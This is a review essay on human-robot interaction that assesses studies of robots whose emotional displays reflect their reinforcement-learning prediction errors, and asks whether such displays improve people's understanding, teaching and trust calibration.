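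The iCub ratings call for caution because all 23 participants met both the mechanical and the expressive robot, which makes differences in ratings more likely to appear. In the Furhat and Pepper experiments, each person met only one robot, and most ratings did not differ between groups. These design differences could account for much of the pattern, so the results do not show that iCub's display worked and the others did not.

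Habibian and colleagues found that researchers usually measure people's understanding of a learning robot with questionnaires after the interaction. People typically rate their agreement with a statement like "I could tell what the robot had learned", but they can agree and be wrong. After reviewing the available methods, Habibian and colleagues write that it is still unclear if and when a human teacher and a robot learner reach mutual understanding.

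The review also suggests that the advantage of speech over facial expressions may not hold generally. Habibian and colleagues cite one study in which short spoken messages helped people find errors in a robot's policy better than longer explanations did, and another in which well-designed artificial sounds conveyed a robot's internal state more quickly than speech. Furhat's short sentences may have helped, but a descending tone might have served the same purpose without a claim that the robot was "doing great".

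### What the studies measured

| Study | What people saw or heard | What the study measured | Meaning of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matarese and Sciutti | Gaze, hesitation and face | When people began to give feedback | What the robot will do next |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, Pepper | Reactions with or without a display of certainty | Whether people believed it had learned from them | How far it has learned |
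| Angelopoulos and colleagues, Furhat | Speech, face or a mixture | When people pressed the stop button | Whether it has finished |
| Hirschmanner and colleagues | Pointing or a vocabulary on a screen | Performance and knowledge of the system's state | How far it has learned |
| Pynadath and colleagues | Written explanations from a decision tree | Transparency and the match between trust and competence | Why it chose an action |
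| *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* | Explanations in language or as a tree | Predictions of the agent's behaviour | What the robot will do next |
| Bagheri and colleagues | A list of possible next parts | Whether people supplied the missing rules | How far it has learned |

None of the three studies of emotional displays directly tested whether people could tell why the robot acted as it did. This is a serious omission, because the main argument for displaying prediction errors is that they help people tell whether a robot is exploring or mistaken. In the bedroom example, the exploring robot would look mildly pleased and the mistaken one distressed. It is still unknown whether an ordinary person would interpret those expressions correctly.

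Researchers could use existing methods to test whether emotional displays help observers understand the robot. Hilpert and colleagues showed people recordings of robots and asked what the robots knew and how they made decisions. A new experiment could use a recording in which the robot enters some rooms it rates poorly and others it wrongly rates highly. After each step, people would say whether the robot was trying something out or believed this was the best choice. Everyone would watch the same movements, so better answers could only come from the display.

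People who guessed would be right half the time. If the display raised accuracy to 65 per cent, and each person judged only one step, researchers would need about 170 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. They would need fewer if each person judged several steps. They should also ask people which emotion they saw, because a display can fail simply by being hard to read. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (2026) reports that observers of a small robot called Reachy Mini could perceive its emotional expressions, "but not uniformly so".

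A test of emotional displays should include one group that sees no display and another that sees the same error as a plain bar that rises and falls. Habibian and colleagues used a similar arrangement in a small study in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair. In one condition, people could only watch the arm. In the other two, the robot showed the same information about what it had learned, either on a monitor or through an augmented-reality headset and a vibrating wristband. They report that communicating the robot's learning improved the interaction overall. For emotional displays, comparing the face with the bar would show whether the emotion helps beyond the information it conveys. If people judged the robot equally well with both, a designer could choose whichever was cheaper and less likely to mislead.

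## Whether people teach better and the robot learns faster

An emotional display can help only if it changes what the teacher does in a way that the learning algorithm can use. A teacher may understand a robot better without teaching it better, and better teaching may not speed up the robot's learning. Researchers studied both of these steps with simpler signals, such as gaze and bar charts, before they turned to displays based on prediction errors.

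### Gaze and bar charts

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) used "transparency" to mean the ways a learner can communicate the state of its internal process to a teacher. They drew on child development research and favoured gesture, gaze and hesitation as signals. Their test platform was Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which people train a simulated robot by setting a coloured reward bar.

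In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that people who played the game changed how they taught as they formed a mental model of the learner. The players used rewards to guide the learner as well as to judge it, and they gave more positive than negative feedback overall. MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, concludes that an agent should make its model of the task visible to get the best training, for example by looking at what it intends to use next.

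In one version of the game, people could recommend actions to the agent, and its gaze showed when it was uncertain and what it might do. According to the summary in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), the gaze reduced redundant guidance but did not further improve the agent's learning. The same could happen with the drinks robot. If it looks at the hallway door before moving, its owner can see that it has chosen well and keep quiet. The robot would have gone down the hallway anyway, so it still needs as many trips to learn. But the gaze saves the owner some effort, which is useful because people tire of teaching.

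*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) measured how two bar charts affected both teaching and learning. People could train a Tetris-playing agent online as often as they liked over seven days. The agent decided where each piece should land, and people pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. The agent learned with TAMER, a method that predicts how much reward a person will give for each possible action and takes the one with the highest prediction.

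The researchers analysed data from 51 people. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw how many lines the agent had cleared in each game so far, and 19 saw how uncertain the agent was about each move.

| What people saw | Training time | Feedback given | Lines per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | Baseline | Baseline | 927 |
| Game and performance chart | 220% more | 165% more | 1,242 |
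| Game and uncertainty chart | 128% more | 390% more | 645 |

People who saw either chart trained for longer and gave more feedback. The effect on the agents is much less certain. Agents trained with the performance chart cleared about a third more lines than the baseline agents. Li and colleagues state in their abstract that performance increased with this chart, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Agents trained with the uncertainty chart cleared nearly a third fewer lines than the baseline agents, which was not significant either (p = 0.24). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, so the usual two-tailed test would double them.

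If the shortfall is real, it needs explaining, because these agents received almost five times as much feedback as the baseline agents. The way the chart worked suggests an explanation. It plotted this quantity:

U = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

The three distances measure how much the current board differs from the three most similar boards on which the agent has already received feedback. Suppose they are 4, 6 and 10, so U is 5.5. As soon as the person responds, the current board joins the list at a distance of 0. The distances become 0, 4 and 6, and U falls to 2.1. U falls by the same amount whether the person praised a good move, praised a terrible one or pressed a key at random.

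People who saw this chart spread their feedback over a wide range of boards, including stacks with a hump in the middle, where Li and colleagues think feedback helped little. The researchers suspect that people were trying to shrink the bars instead of teaching Tetris, and quote the management saying "you get what you measure". Their 2015 article adds a simulation in which trainers distracted in this way gave poor feedback. The simulation shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it is what happened.

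The same could happen with a robot's face. If praise counts as reward, a teacher who likes to see the robot smile can make it smile by praising it more than it predicted, whatever it has just done.

More feedback is therefore a poor sign of better teaching. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier agent that chose worse actions whenever its trainer's feedback became sparse. Its trainers gave feedback more often than the trainers of ordinary agents, but it performed worse than those agents.

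### Teaching a robot three colours

The NAO experiment measured how displays computed from prediction errors affected learning. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens randomly assigned 61 adults, aged about 31 on average, to teach one of three versions of the robot. Twenty people taught a neutral robot that said things like "Okay" and "Thank you". Another 20 taught one that showed joy, distress, hope and fear. The remaining 21 taught one that showed the same emotions and also named the colour that the hope or fear was about.

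On each turn, the robot asked which colour its eyes should be. The person named red, green or blue, the robot chose one of the three colours, and the person told it whether it was right. The robot learned with SARSA and explored with an epsilon-greedy rule in which ε fell over time. To rule out misunderstandings, the researchers programmed the reward in advance instead of basing it on the person's answer, and nobody gave an answer that contradicted it.

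People had ten minutes to teach the robot, which was more than enough. A colour counted as learned once the robot's value estimate for the right choice was above zero, which took one correct choice. The researchers also recorded whether people asked for new colours or ones the robot already knew, and whether they moved on after a success or a failure. Afterwards, people filled in two standard questionnaires about the robot and the experience of using it.

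| What the researchers compared | Difference between the versions |
|---|---|
| Turns needed to learn the colours | None significant |
| Requests for new colours and for known ones | None significant |
| Changing the colour after success or failure | None significant |
| Anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, intelligence | None significant after correction |
| Attractiveness, efficiency, stimulation | None significant |
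| Novelty, from 1 to 5 | 3.69 with emotions, 3.24 without (p = 0.034) |

Even the difference in novelty is doubtful. The researchers corrected the p-value for three comparisons between versions, but not for testing eight scales. An overall test of the four user-experience scales was not significant (p = 0.12). The robot that named its colours could express the same emotions and said more, yet it did not differ significantly from the neutral one in novelty.

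Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that for simple tasks, emotional expressions grounded in RL neither help nor hurt. This is a little too strong, because the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. With 20 people per group, a comparison between two versions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations.

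The experiment also did not directly measure whether people understood the robot. The closest scale was perspicuity, which covers how clear and easy to learn a product seems, but the researchers dropped it because people's answers to its questions were too inconsistent. People may have learned nothing new from the display, or they may have learned something they had no way of using, and the results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

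The master's thesis *Is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning enhanced if the robot emotes its learning progress?* (Lycklama à Nijeholt, 2023) reports the same experiment, with the same 61 participants and three versions, so it does not count as a second null result.

### Why the colours task could not show much

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens give three reasons for the lack of an effect. The task was so simple that people could follow it without help. People could not tell from the emotions what to do differently. The robot only tried the colour a person had asked for, so nobody needed to step in.

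A short calculation supports their point about simplicity. Suppose a wrong choice leaves the robot with a negative estimate, so the next time someone asks for that colour it picks an option it has not tried. It is then equally likely to need one, two or three attempts to get a colour right, so it needs two on average, or six for all three colours. Asking in a different order does not change this total. The total rises only if the teacher asks for a colour the robot already knows. She hardly needs an emotional display to avoid that mistake, because she can see the robot's eyes and has just told it whether they were right.

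The display might sometimes even have encouraged teachers to ask for something the robot had already learned. The robot calculated hope and fear only from transitions it had observed. If it said it was hoping for red, it had probably already turned its eyes red correctly, so red counted as learned. A teacher who then asked for red to please the robot would have wasted a turn.

Lycklama à Nijeholt had considered the opposite problem with fear, that a teacher might avoid a task the robot was afraid of, so the robot would never learn it. In the colours task, the best response was to ignore the fear and ask for the colour anyway. People apparently did so, since they chose colours in much the same way with all three robots.

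The lack of autonomy matters because the most plausible uses of hope and fear involve stopping a robot before it acts. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens give two examples. If a robot's fear correctly signals danger ahead, a teacher can steer it somewhere else. If it shows hope because it has wrongly predicted a benefit, a teacher who knows better can stop it.

The example of false hope depends on how the designer computes hope. Suppose the drinks robot has mastered its route, and its owner knows that someone has just emptied the fridge. If the robot shows its value estimate as hope, she can see its mistake and call it back. If it shows only anticipated positive errors, it looks blank, and she gets no warning when the robot is most confidently wrong.

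The programmed reward is another reason, though the researchers do not list it. In most interactive RL, people influence the learner mainly through the feedback they give. Here, being kinder or harsher would not have changed what the robot learned. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also removed the most likely way for an emotional display to affect learning.

The two researchers turn their reasons into three criteria for future experiments:

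- The task should be too complex for the teacher to follow the whole process easily.
- The emotion should tell the teacher how to change the robot's actions.
- The robot should have enough autonomy for the teacher to intervene in response to its emotions.

These are sensible minimum requirements, but the Tetris experiment suggests that they are not enough. Tetris has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states, the agent chose every placement itself, and the uncertainty chart was supposed to show people where it needed their feedback. People responded strongly to the chart, but the agents did not perform better. A signal can lead a teacher to do something that doesn't help the agent learn, so the criterion about informative emotions should also require that following the signal improves the policy. Researchers could check this before recruiting participants by running the learner with a simulated teacher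 who always does what the display suggests.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens also suggest counting constructive interventions instead of turns. Some interventions are not constructive. An owner who pulls the robot out of the bedroom teaches it nothing about which door is better if it was only exploring and already rated the hallway higher. In a simulated flat, researchers could work out the true value of every action and count only the interventions that corrected a wrong ranking.

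### Higher ratings for Pepper

In the Pepper study, people's feedback did control what the robot learned. Angelopoulos and colleagues based the task on the board game Mastermind. Each of the 28 participants chose a secret code of two balls, each in one of three colours. Order did not matter, so there were six possible codes. The robot guessed by pointing at one ball and then another, and the person rated each complete guess from −3 to 3.

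The rating counted as the reward for the complete guess. The robot then passed part of the resulting value back to the partial guesses that could have led to that guess. For example, if it pointed at red and green and received a 2, it learned that red and green were both promising first choices. This let it find the code within a few attempts, so the session did not become dull.

Both versions of Pepper reacted to ratings with joy or sadness, so the study had no group without emotional displays. It tested only the effect of adding a display of certainty during pointing, which did not significantly increase transparency.

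Angelopoulos and colleagues had also predicted that people would empathise more with the robot that displayed its certainty and would therefore rate it more generously. Its mean rating was 0.93, against 0.09 for the other version (p = 0.07). They call this a tendency but also say it confirmed their hypothesis, which it did not at the usual threshold of 0.05. Their figures imply a difference of 0.84 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.8. They had predicted the direction, and a one-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.04, but they don't report having planned one.

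The claim that one robot attracted more empathy rests on the ratings alone, and even a significant result would not have shown that people felt more empathy. People filled in the study's empathy questionnaire before they met the robot, so it measured only how empathetic they were to begin with. The two groups scored about the same, 3.2 and 3.1 out of 5.

The ratings might instead reflect how well the robot guessed. Suppose a strict teacher gives −2 when neither ball is right and 1 when one of them is. A robot that makes four complete misses and two near misses gets an average of −1, while a robot that makes one complete miss and two near misses gets an average of 0, even though the teacher was equally strict with both. Angelopoulos and colleagues do not report how many attempts each robot needed or how close its guesses were, so readers cannot tell whether the teachers were more generous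 or the robot guessed better. They also cannot tell whether the robot learned faster.

If people really were more generous, the cause was probably the pointing, because both robots showed sadness at criticism. People might give higher ratings to a robot whose hand wavers because they feel sorry for it, or to one that points quickly and firmly because it looks competent. Comparing the ratings that followed each kind of pointing would help to decide between these explanations.

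More people changed their teaching strategy with the robot that displayed its certainty (six people, or 43%, against two, or 14%), but the difference was not significant. One person who changed strategy rated the first five guesses at 2.4 on average and later ones at −0.8, explaining that "between humans, positive reinforcement works, but not with robots". Angelopoulos and colleagues interpret such changes as a sign of transparency, but they could equally be a sign of frustration, since people also change their approach when it seems to have failed.

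Generous ratings may have had mixed effects on this robot's learning. Suppose its estimates start at zero. If the teacher rates a wrong guess −1, its estimate drops below those of the untried codes, so the robot tries another code. If the teacher generously rates it 1 instead, its estimate rises above theirs, and the robot repeats the guess until it happens to try another code. But praise for a near miss can help, because it makes the robot more likely to start with a ball that belongs to the code.

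### How sympathy can stop a robot reaching its goal

Softened feedback can do more damage when a robot can repeat actions indefinitely. In an invented example, a robot is two steps from its goal, and its teacher gives 1 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. The robot treats her feedback as reward, with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The robot could also step forward and back for ever. If b is the rating for a step back, this earns:

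1 + 0.9b + 0.9² + 0.9³b + … = (1 + 0.9b) / (1 − 0.81)

With b at −1, going back and forth is worth about 0.5, so the robot does better by going to the goal. But if the robot looks so sad after each punishment that the teacher softens the −1 to −0.2, going back and forth is worth about 4.3, more than twice as much as reaching the goal.

| Rating for a step back | Value of going to the goal | Value of going back and forth |
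|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| −0.71 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

The teacher's feedback would still look normal to a colleague, because she approves of every step forward and disapproves of every step back. But any punishment weaker than about −0.71 makes the loop worth more than the goal. A longer route doesn't help, because the robot chooses between the loop and the goal just before the last step, and that choice is the same however far it has come.

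A larger reward at the goal can remove the problem. In this example, if a step back earns −0.2, the last step has to earn more than about 3.7 to be worth taking, which is above the maximum reward of 3 in the Pepper study. People seem inclined to give such a bonus, since participants in that study told the experimenter that they wanted to give the maximum once the robot had learned the code. The interface had no way to do this, but Angelopoulos and colleagues plan to add one.

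The harm also depends on how the robot interprets feedback. TAMER ignores future feedback, which amounts to setting γ to 0. One step from the goal, a TAMER agent compares 1 for going forward with −0.2 for going back, and goes forward. Li and colleagues explain that a trainer who judges an action already has its long-term consequences in mind, so the agent does not need to add them up again. Such a learner can tolerate a lenient teacher as long as she still rates the better action higher. A −0.2 would also push a learner like COACH, which uses feedback in place of the prediction error, in the right direction, though only a fifth as hard as a −1 would.

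Sympathy for a robot may distort a teacher's earliest feedback the most, because prediction errors shrink with repetition and so the robot looks most distressed at the first punishments. There is some evidence that early distortions also do more harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a virtual agent learned from people's facial expressions, and mistakes in reading those expressions hurt its performance more at the beginning of training than later.

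It is unknown how often sympathy softens feedback this much. People who played Sophie's Kitchen already preferred reward to punishment, so an emotional display would add to an existing bias. Researchers could measure how much it adds with the method MacGlashan and colleagues used for the virtual dog, in which everybody rates the same step. One group would see the robot look sad after earlier punishments, and another would see it stay neutral. Any difference in how harshly the groups punished the next mistake could not come from how the robot performed the task.

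### Harder tasks and clearer requests

Hilpert's workshop paper *Closing the Teacher-Learner Loop* (2024) is about the role of affective signals in interactive RL, but in the studies he and his colleagues published afterwards, people only watched videos of robots. Experiments in which people teach a robot that needs their help have mostly used signals other than emotions.

*Teaching NICO How to Grasp* (Kerzel, Pekarek-Rosin and colleagues, 2020) describes a child-sized humanoid that learned to grasp by putting an object down and picking it up again. A person had to place the object in its hand at the start and recover it if the robot dropped it. The robot asked some of the 24 participants for this help aloud, while for the others it stayed silent and an experimenter gave the instructions. The researchers report that the robot's requests made people more engaged and improved its learning.

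A spoken request tells the person exactly what to do, so it meets the criterion that the colours task failed. NICO can also show facial expressions, and Kerzel and colleagues credit its active, communicative and emotional engagement as a whole, so the comparison does not show what the expressions contributed. They may have contributed little, since someone who hears a robot ask for the object it dropped can tell what to do without seeing a sad face.

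*Guide me through the unexpected* (2025) tested something closer to a display of prediction errors. People taught a robot by demonstration, and the researchers visualised where the robot deviated from expectation. This led people to concentrate their demonstrations where the deviation was high, instead of where the robot failed, as they otherwise would have. In a follow-up simulation, the robot's learning depended significantly on how diverse and widespread the demonstrations were.

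This is further evidence that people teach where a display directs their attention, and it points to a weakness of displaying errors. A robot makes prediction errors only in places it visits, so the robot that always reaches the kitchen by the balcony has none to show in the hallway. An owner who gave demonstrations wherever its face showed surprise or distress would leave out the hallway, the route it most needs to see. She would do better to combine the display with a map of where the robot has been.

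Questionnaires are unlikely to show whether a display improved teaching. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (2023), some people taught a robot by scoring its movements and others by choosing the better of two movements. The robot learned faster from the choices, and a follow-up study attributed the difference to how well people performed as teachers. Yet people's ratings of the experience did not differ significantly. If teachers do not notice such an improvement, their opinion of an emotional robot is weak evidence of how well they taught it.

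A better test would use a flat that is too complicated to take in at a glance and a robot that moves on its own. People could stop the robot, redirect it or rate its actions only a limited number of times, so they would have to decide when it needed help. The main measure would be the number of trips the robot took to find a route close to the best one. With about 64 people in each of two groups, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them.

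The experiment should include a robot without a display and another whose face replays the emotions from a different robot's training session. The second robot would look as lively and attract as much sympathy as one with a genuine display, but its expressions would be unrelated to its own errors. If people taught it as well as they taught the robot with the genuine display, the benefit would come from expressiveness itself and not from information about the robot's learning.

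## Whether trust follows the robot's actual competence

A teacher eventually has to decide when to let the robot work alone. She may do so while it still makes mistakes, or keep supervising it after it no longer needs her. An emotional display could affect this decision even if it doesn't change how she teaches, but it would help her only if it made her trust match the robot's competence more closely.

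### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior that can follow, such as leaving a robot alone in the kitchen. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, since an owner in a hurry may fetch a drink herself even if she trusts the robot to do it.

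Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. Both have caused problems with ordinary automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

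Lee and See also say that trust has good resolution if it changes a lot when the system's capability changes a lot. It has high specificity if it applies to a particular function or moment, as when an owner trusts the robot with a can but not with a full glass. Their advice to designers begins, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

A higher average trust score therefore does not show that a display has improved calibration. To measure calibration, researchers have to compare how often people rely on the robot when it is competent with how often they rely on it when it is not. In this invented example, each robot is right half the time.

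| | Relies when the robot is right | Relies when it is wrong | Average reliance | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain robot | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Expressive robot | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |

People rely on the expressive robot more, but they make worse decisions about when to rely on it. The gap between the first two columns shrinks from 40 points to 20, so their reliance depends less on whether the robot is right. Average reliance alone can also make people's judgment look better than it is. Someone who tossed a coin on every trip would rely on the robot 50% of the time, which matches its success rate, without telling good trips from bad ones.

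Trust can also fail to rise when people understand a robot better. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), people predicted a robot's behaviour more accurately when its body motion signalled what it was about to do, but their trust did not rise, and their mean confidence in their predictions fell from about 4.7 to 4.2. Text and audio signals received the highest trust ratings.

### A calm robot on the wrong route

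A display driven by prediction error has a basic weakness as a guide to trust. It shows whether the robot's estimates agree with its experience, but not whether its policy is good. Suppose the balcony route is worth 2 and the hallway route 5, and each trip is a single choice between them. The robot tried the hallway once, when a suitcase blocked it, and has used the balcony ever since. Its estimate for the balcony is 2. Two quantities then describe its next trip:

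Prediction error = reward − estimate for the chosen route = 2 − 2 = 0

Shortfall = value of the best route − value of the chosen route = 5 − 2 = 3

The owner needs to know the shortfall, but the robot can display only the error, because it has not learned that the hallway is worth 5. It shows no distress, and if it displayed certainty as Pepper does, it would show hope.

The display can even suggest the opposite of a robot's actual competence. For example, two robots might each have a learning rate of 0.5 and always take the route they rate highest. One starts by rating both routes 0, and the other starts by rating both 10. Designers sometimes choose high starting values so that each disappointing result pushes the robot to try something else. Both robots happen to take the balcony first.

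| Trip | Robot that starts at 0 | Error | Robot that starts at 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balcony | +2 | Balcony | −8 |
| 2 | Balcony | +1 | Hallway | −5 |
| 3 | Balcony | +0.5 | Hallway | −2.5 |
| 4 | Balcony | +0.25 | Hallway | −1.25 |
| 5 | Balcony | +0.125 | Balcony | −4 |
| 6 | Balcony | +0.0625 | Hallway | −0.625 |

The first robot shows joy on every trip and never discovers the hallway. The second shows distress on every trip, although from the sixth trip on it always takes the better route. An owner who trusted the robot that shows joy would be trusting the less competent one.

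Chance can also make a robot with a good policy look distressed, as it did with the full glass. Suppose the hallway gives a reward of 8 when it is empty and 2 when someone is in the way, each half the time, so the average is still 5. A robot that has correctly learned this average has an error of +3 on good trips and −3 on bad ones. On a bad trip it shows distress at a reward of 2, while the balcony robot receives the same reward and stays calm. The certainty rule would not help, because with a learning rate of 0.5, one bad trip lowers the hallway estimate from 5 to 3.5, and the rule would display this 30% change as fear.

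People may under-trust the hallway robot even without the face. In the research Lee and See review, a system's worst behaviour tended to determine how far people trusted it, and a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. The balcony robot has a large constant fault. A display that draws attention to every unlucky trip would probably add to this bias.

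Part of the problem is that people are likely to mistake information about a robot's process for information about its performance. Lee and See define performance as how well a system achieves the user's goals, and process as how it operates. A prediction error belongs to the process, but a smile looks like a report on performance. The Furhat experiment could not have revealed this confusion because it compared people's use of the stop button with the convergence of the estimates, so accepting the balcony robot would have counted as correct.

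### The robot that dropped an egg

People can prefer an expressive robot for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) asked people to choose a kitchen assistant from three versions of the same humanoid robot, BERT2. The robot handed them polystyrene eggs and salt for an imaginary omelette. Everyone met all three versions, in varying order. The researchers recruited 23 people aged 22 to 72 and discarded the data of two because the robot had malfunctioned.

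BERT A was silent and never dropped an egg. BERT B was also silent but dropped one, then tried again with its palm facing up. BERT C dropped an egg too, but it apologised, looked sad and warned the person that it would try a different method. It also asked before each handover whether the person was ready, which made the session about 50% longer.

| Robot | People who gave it the job | Mean trust, from 1 to 5 | Mean satisfaction, from 1 to 5 |
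|---|---|---|---|
| A: silent, no mistake | 6 | 2.57 | 2.23 |
| B: silent, dropped an egg | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| C: expressive, dropped an egg | 15 | 2.66 | 2.76 |

People trusted both A and C significantly more than B, but their trust in A and C did not differ significantly. Fifteen of the 21 people preferred C to A. This preference is uncertain, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if people were equally likely to choose either. Two of the 15 also said they would reconsider if the task were for work.

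The comparison between B and C is more interesting for calibration, because both robots dropped an egg and people trusted C more. Some of the extra trust may have been reasonable. A robot that announces a new way of handing over an egg is easier to work with, and B's change of method startled almost everyone. But the experiment can't show whether expressiveness made people's trust less sensitive to mistakes, because it did not include an expressive robot that made no mistakes. Dropping an egg lowered trust in the silent robot by 0.57 points. If a faultless version of C had scored 3.23, the mistake would have lowered trust in the expressive robot by the same amount. A lower score would have meant that expressiveness reduced the loss of trust.

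The study also cannot separate the effect of the sad face from that of the apology, the questions and the warning. Broekens and Chetouani cite the study as evidence that transparency through emotion matters to users. It does show that people value a communicative robot, but BERT's sadness was scripted, so it could not give them any information about a learning process.

The study also shows a problem with asking people for their opinion in front of the robot. BERT C ended by asking whether it had got the job. One woman answered "maybe", then "yes" when the robot did not understand her, but chose BERT A in the questionnaire. Teachers tended to rate the Pepper that showed its certainty more generously, but those ratings do not measure trust either.

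### Experiments that vary both behaviour and competence

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied both the emotional display and the competence of a robot that was actually learning. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In it, 80 students took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. The researchers told all the students that the dog was still in training, but a hidden operator controlled it.

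The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and either attentive or inattentive. The attentive dog followed the person around, did a "happy dance" when the person found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the person found a useless one. Its displays responded to the person's results, not to its own prediction errors.

Each person then solved nine picture puzzles after seeing which answer the dog recommended. The dog was right on the first three, which were easy, and wrong on five of the harder ones. The researchers measured how often people chose the same wrong answer as the dog on those five.

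After a search with an incompetent dog, people followed its wrong advice more often if it had been attentive (p = 0.05). They followed the attentive, incompetent dog about as often as they followed the competent dogs. The pattern was stronger in trust ratings. In interviews, 68% of people who had worked with the attentive, incompetent dog reported high trust, compared with 30% of those whose incompetent dog had ignored them. One participant admitted that the dog was not always right but trusted it because it seemed like something to "count on".

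This looks like over-trust, but the researchers scored only reliance on wrong advice, and assessing calibration also requires measuring reliance on good advice. Someone who followed every recommendation would get the same score as someone who followed only the bad ones. The dog also gave all four groups the same puzzle advice, so its competence at puzzles never varied. People who followed the competent dog's wrong answers were making a mistake too, since skill at finding cubes is weak evidence of skill at puzzles. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low functional specificity.

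Manor and colleagues see attentiveness as valuable for robots that learn from people, because it could preserve trust early in learning. That trust can keep people from giving up on a robot that would have improved, but it is dangerous if they act on the robot's advice in the meantime.

Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), however, report that errors by the robot Pepper made people more suspicious, especially when it was expressive. They had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with it. According to humanoid.guide's *Pepper study finds expressive errors erode humanoid robot trust*, Pepper gave sound advice in some interactions, and interrupted people or made illogical suggestions in others. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with one group, and stayed motionless with another. The researchers recorded whether people followed its advice, their brain activity, and their levels of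 oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* adds that errors lowered trust but raised oxytocin whether or not the robot was expressive, so a bodily sign of attachment is not a reliable measure of trust.

The two results may be compatible. A dog that misses a cube can still be good company, but a conversation partner that seems attentive and then interrupts has failed at what its behaviour led people to expect. This explanation is untested. humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* notes that the participants were all young men, that the errors were conversational and that researchers controlled the robot. A steeper loss of trust also does not necessarily mean that trust is better calibrated, since people might keep rejecting the expressive robot's advice after it became sound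 again.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) followed trust step by step as thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that carried a small screen and speaker. The robot delivered bricks in one task and counted them in the other. It looked glad after a success, and after a failure it looked sad, apologised and asked for a second chance.

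| Mean trust, from 0 to 100 | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and a glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After a sad face and an apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the lost trust that returned | 44% | 38% |

The robot did nothing between the second and third ratings to show that it had become more competent, so its performance gave people no reason to trust it more. But every robot apologised, and with no neutral version for comparison, Naderi and colleagues cannot tell how much trust would have returned without an apology. After the failed delivery and the apology, people's ratings of the robot's warmth returned to the high 70s, while their ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s, a difference that a single trust score would have hidden.

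### Showing what the robot has not tried

The balcony robot could give its owner a better warning by showing how uncertain its estimates of the other routes are. If it has taken a route n times, the uncertainty in its average reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. After 100 trips by the balcony and one by the hallway, 1/√n is 0.1 for the balcony and 1 for the hallway. The robot could glance at the hallway door with a curious expression as it set off for the balcony.

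A display of curiosity would have to be selective, because a flat contains many things a robot has hardly tried. The robot could show curiosity only about options that could plausibly turn out better. Suppose it adds three times the uncertainty to each estimate. The hallway, with an estimate of 1 and an uncertainty of 1, comes to 4, and the balcony comes to 2.3, so the robot glances at the hallway. A cellar door with an estimate of −5 after one visit comes to −2, so the robot doesn't glance at it. An owner who sees the glance and knows that the hallway is the shorter way could send the robot there, though the glance alone doesn't mean that the hallway is better.

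This remedy doesn't always work. If the robot had tried the hallway 100 times while builders were blocking it, the count would make it seem that the robot knew the route well. A robot with a camera also rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, so it needs an estimate of uncertainty instead of a count.

A robot could show doubt partly through the movements described in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, which vary in how committed and how vigilant the robot looks. But those movements express uncertainty about what the robot perceives, and a robot may see both doors clearly without knowing which is better. A designer would have to make clear which kind of doubt a hesitant arm movement expresses.

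Lee and See also recommend showing a system's past performance and how that performance varied with the situation. For the balcony robot, this could be a record of how long each trip took. The owner can compare those times with how long her own walk to the kitchen takes, but she has no such outside standard for a prediction error.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. Showing people when the robot may fail would reduce over-trust, and demonstrating its capabilities would reduce under-trust. The paper also calls for standardised signals of capability and limitation, similar to traffic signals, so that people do not have to learn a new set for every robot.

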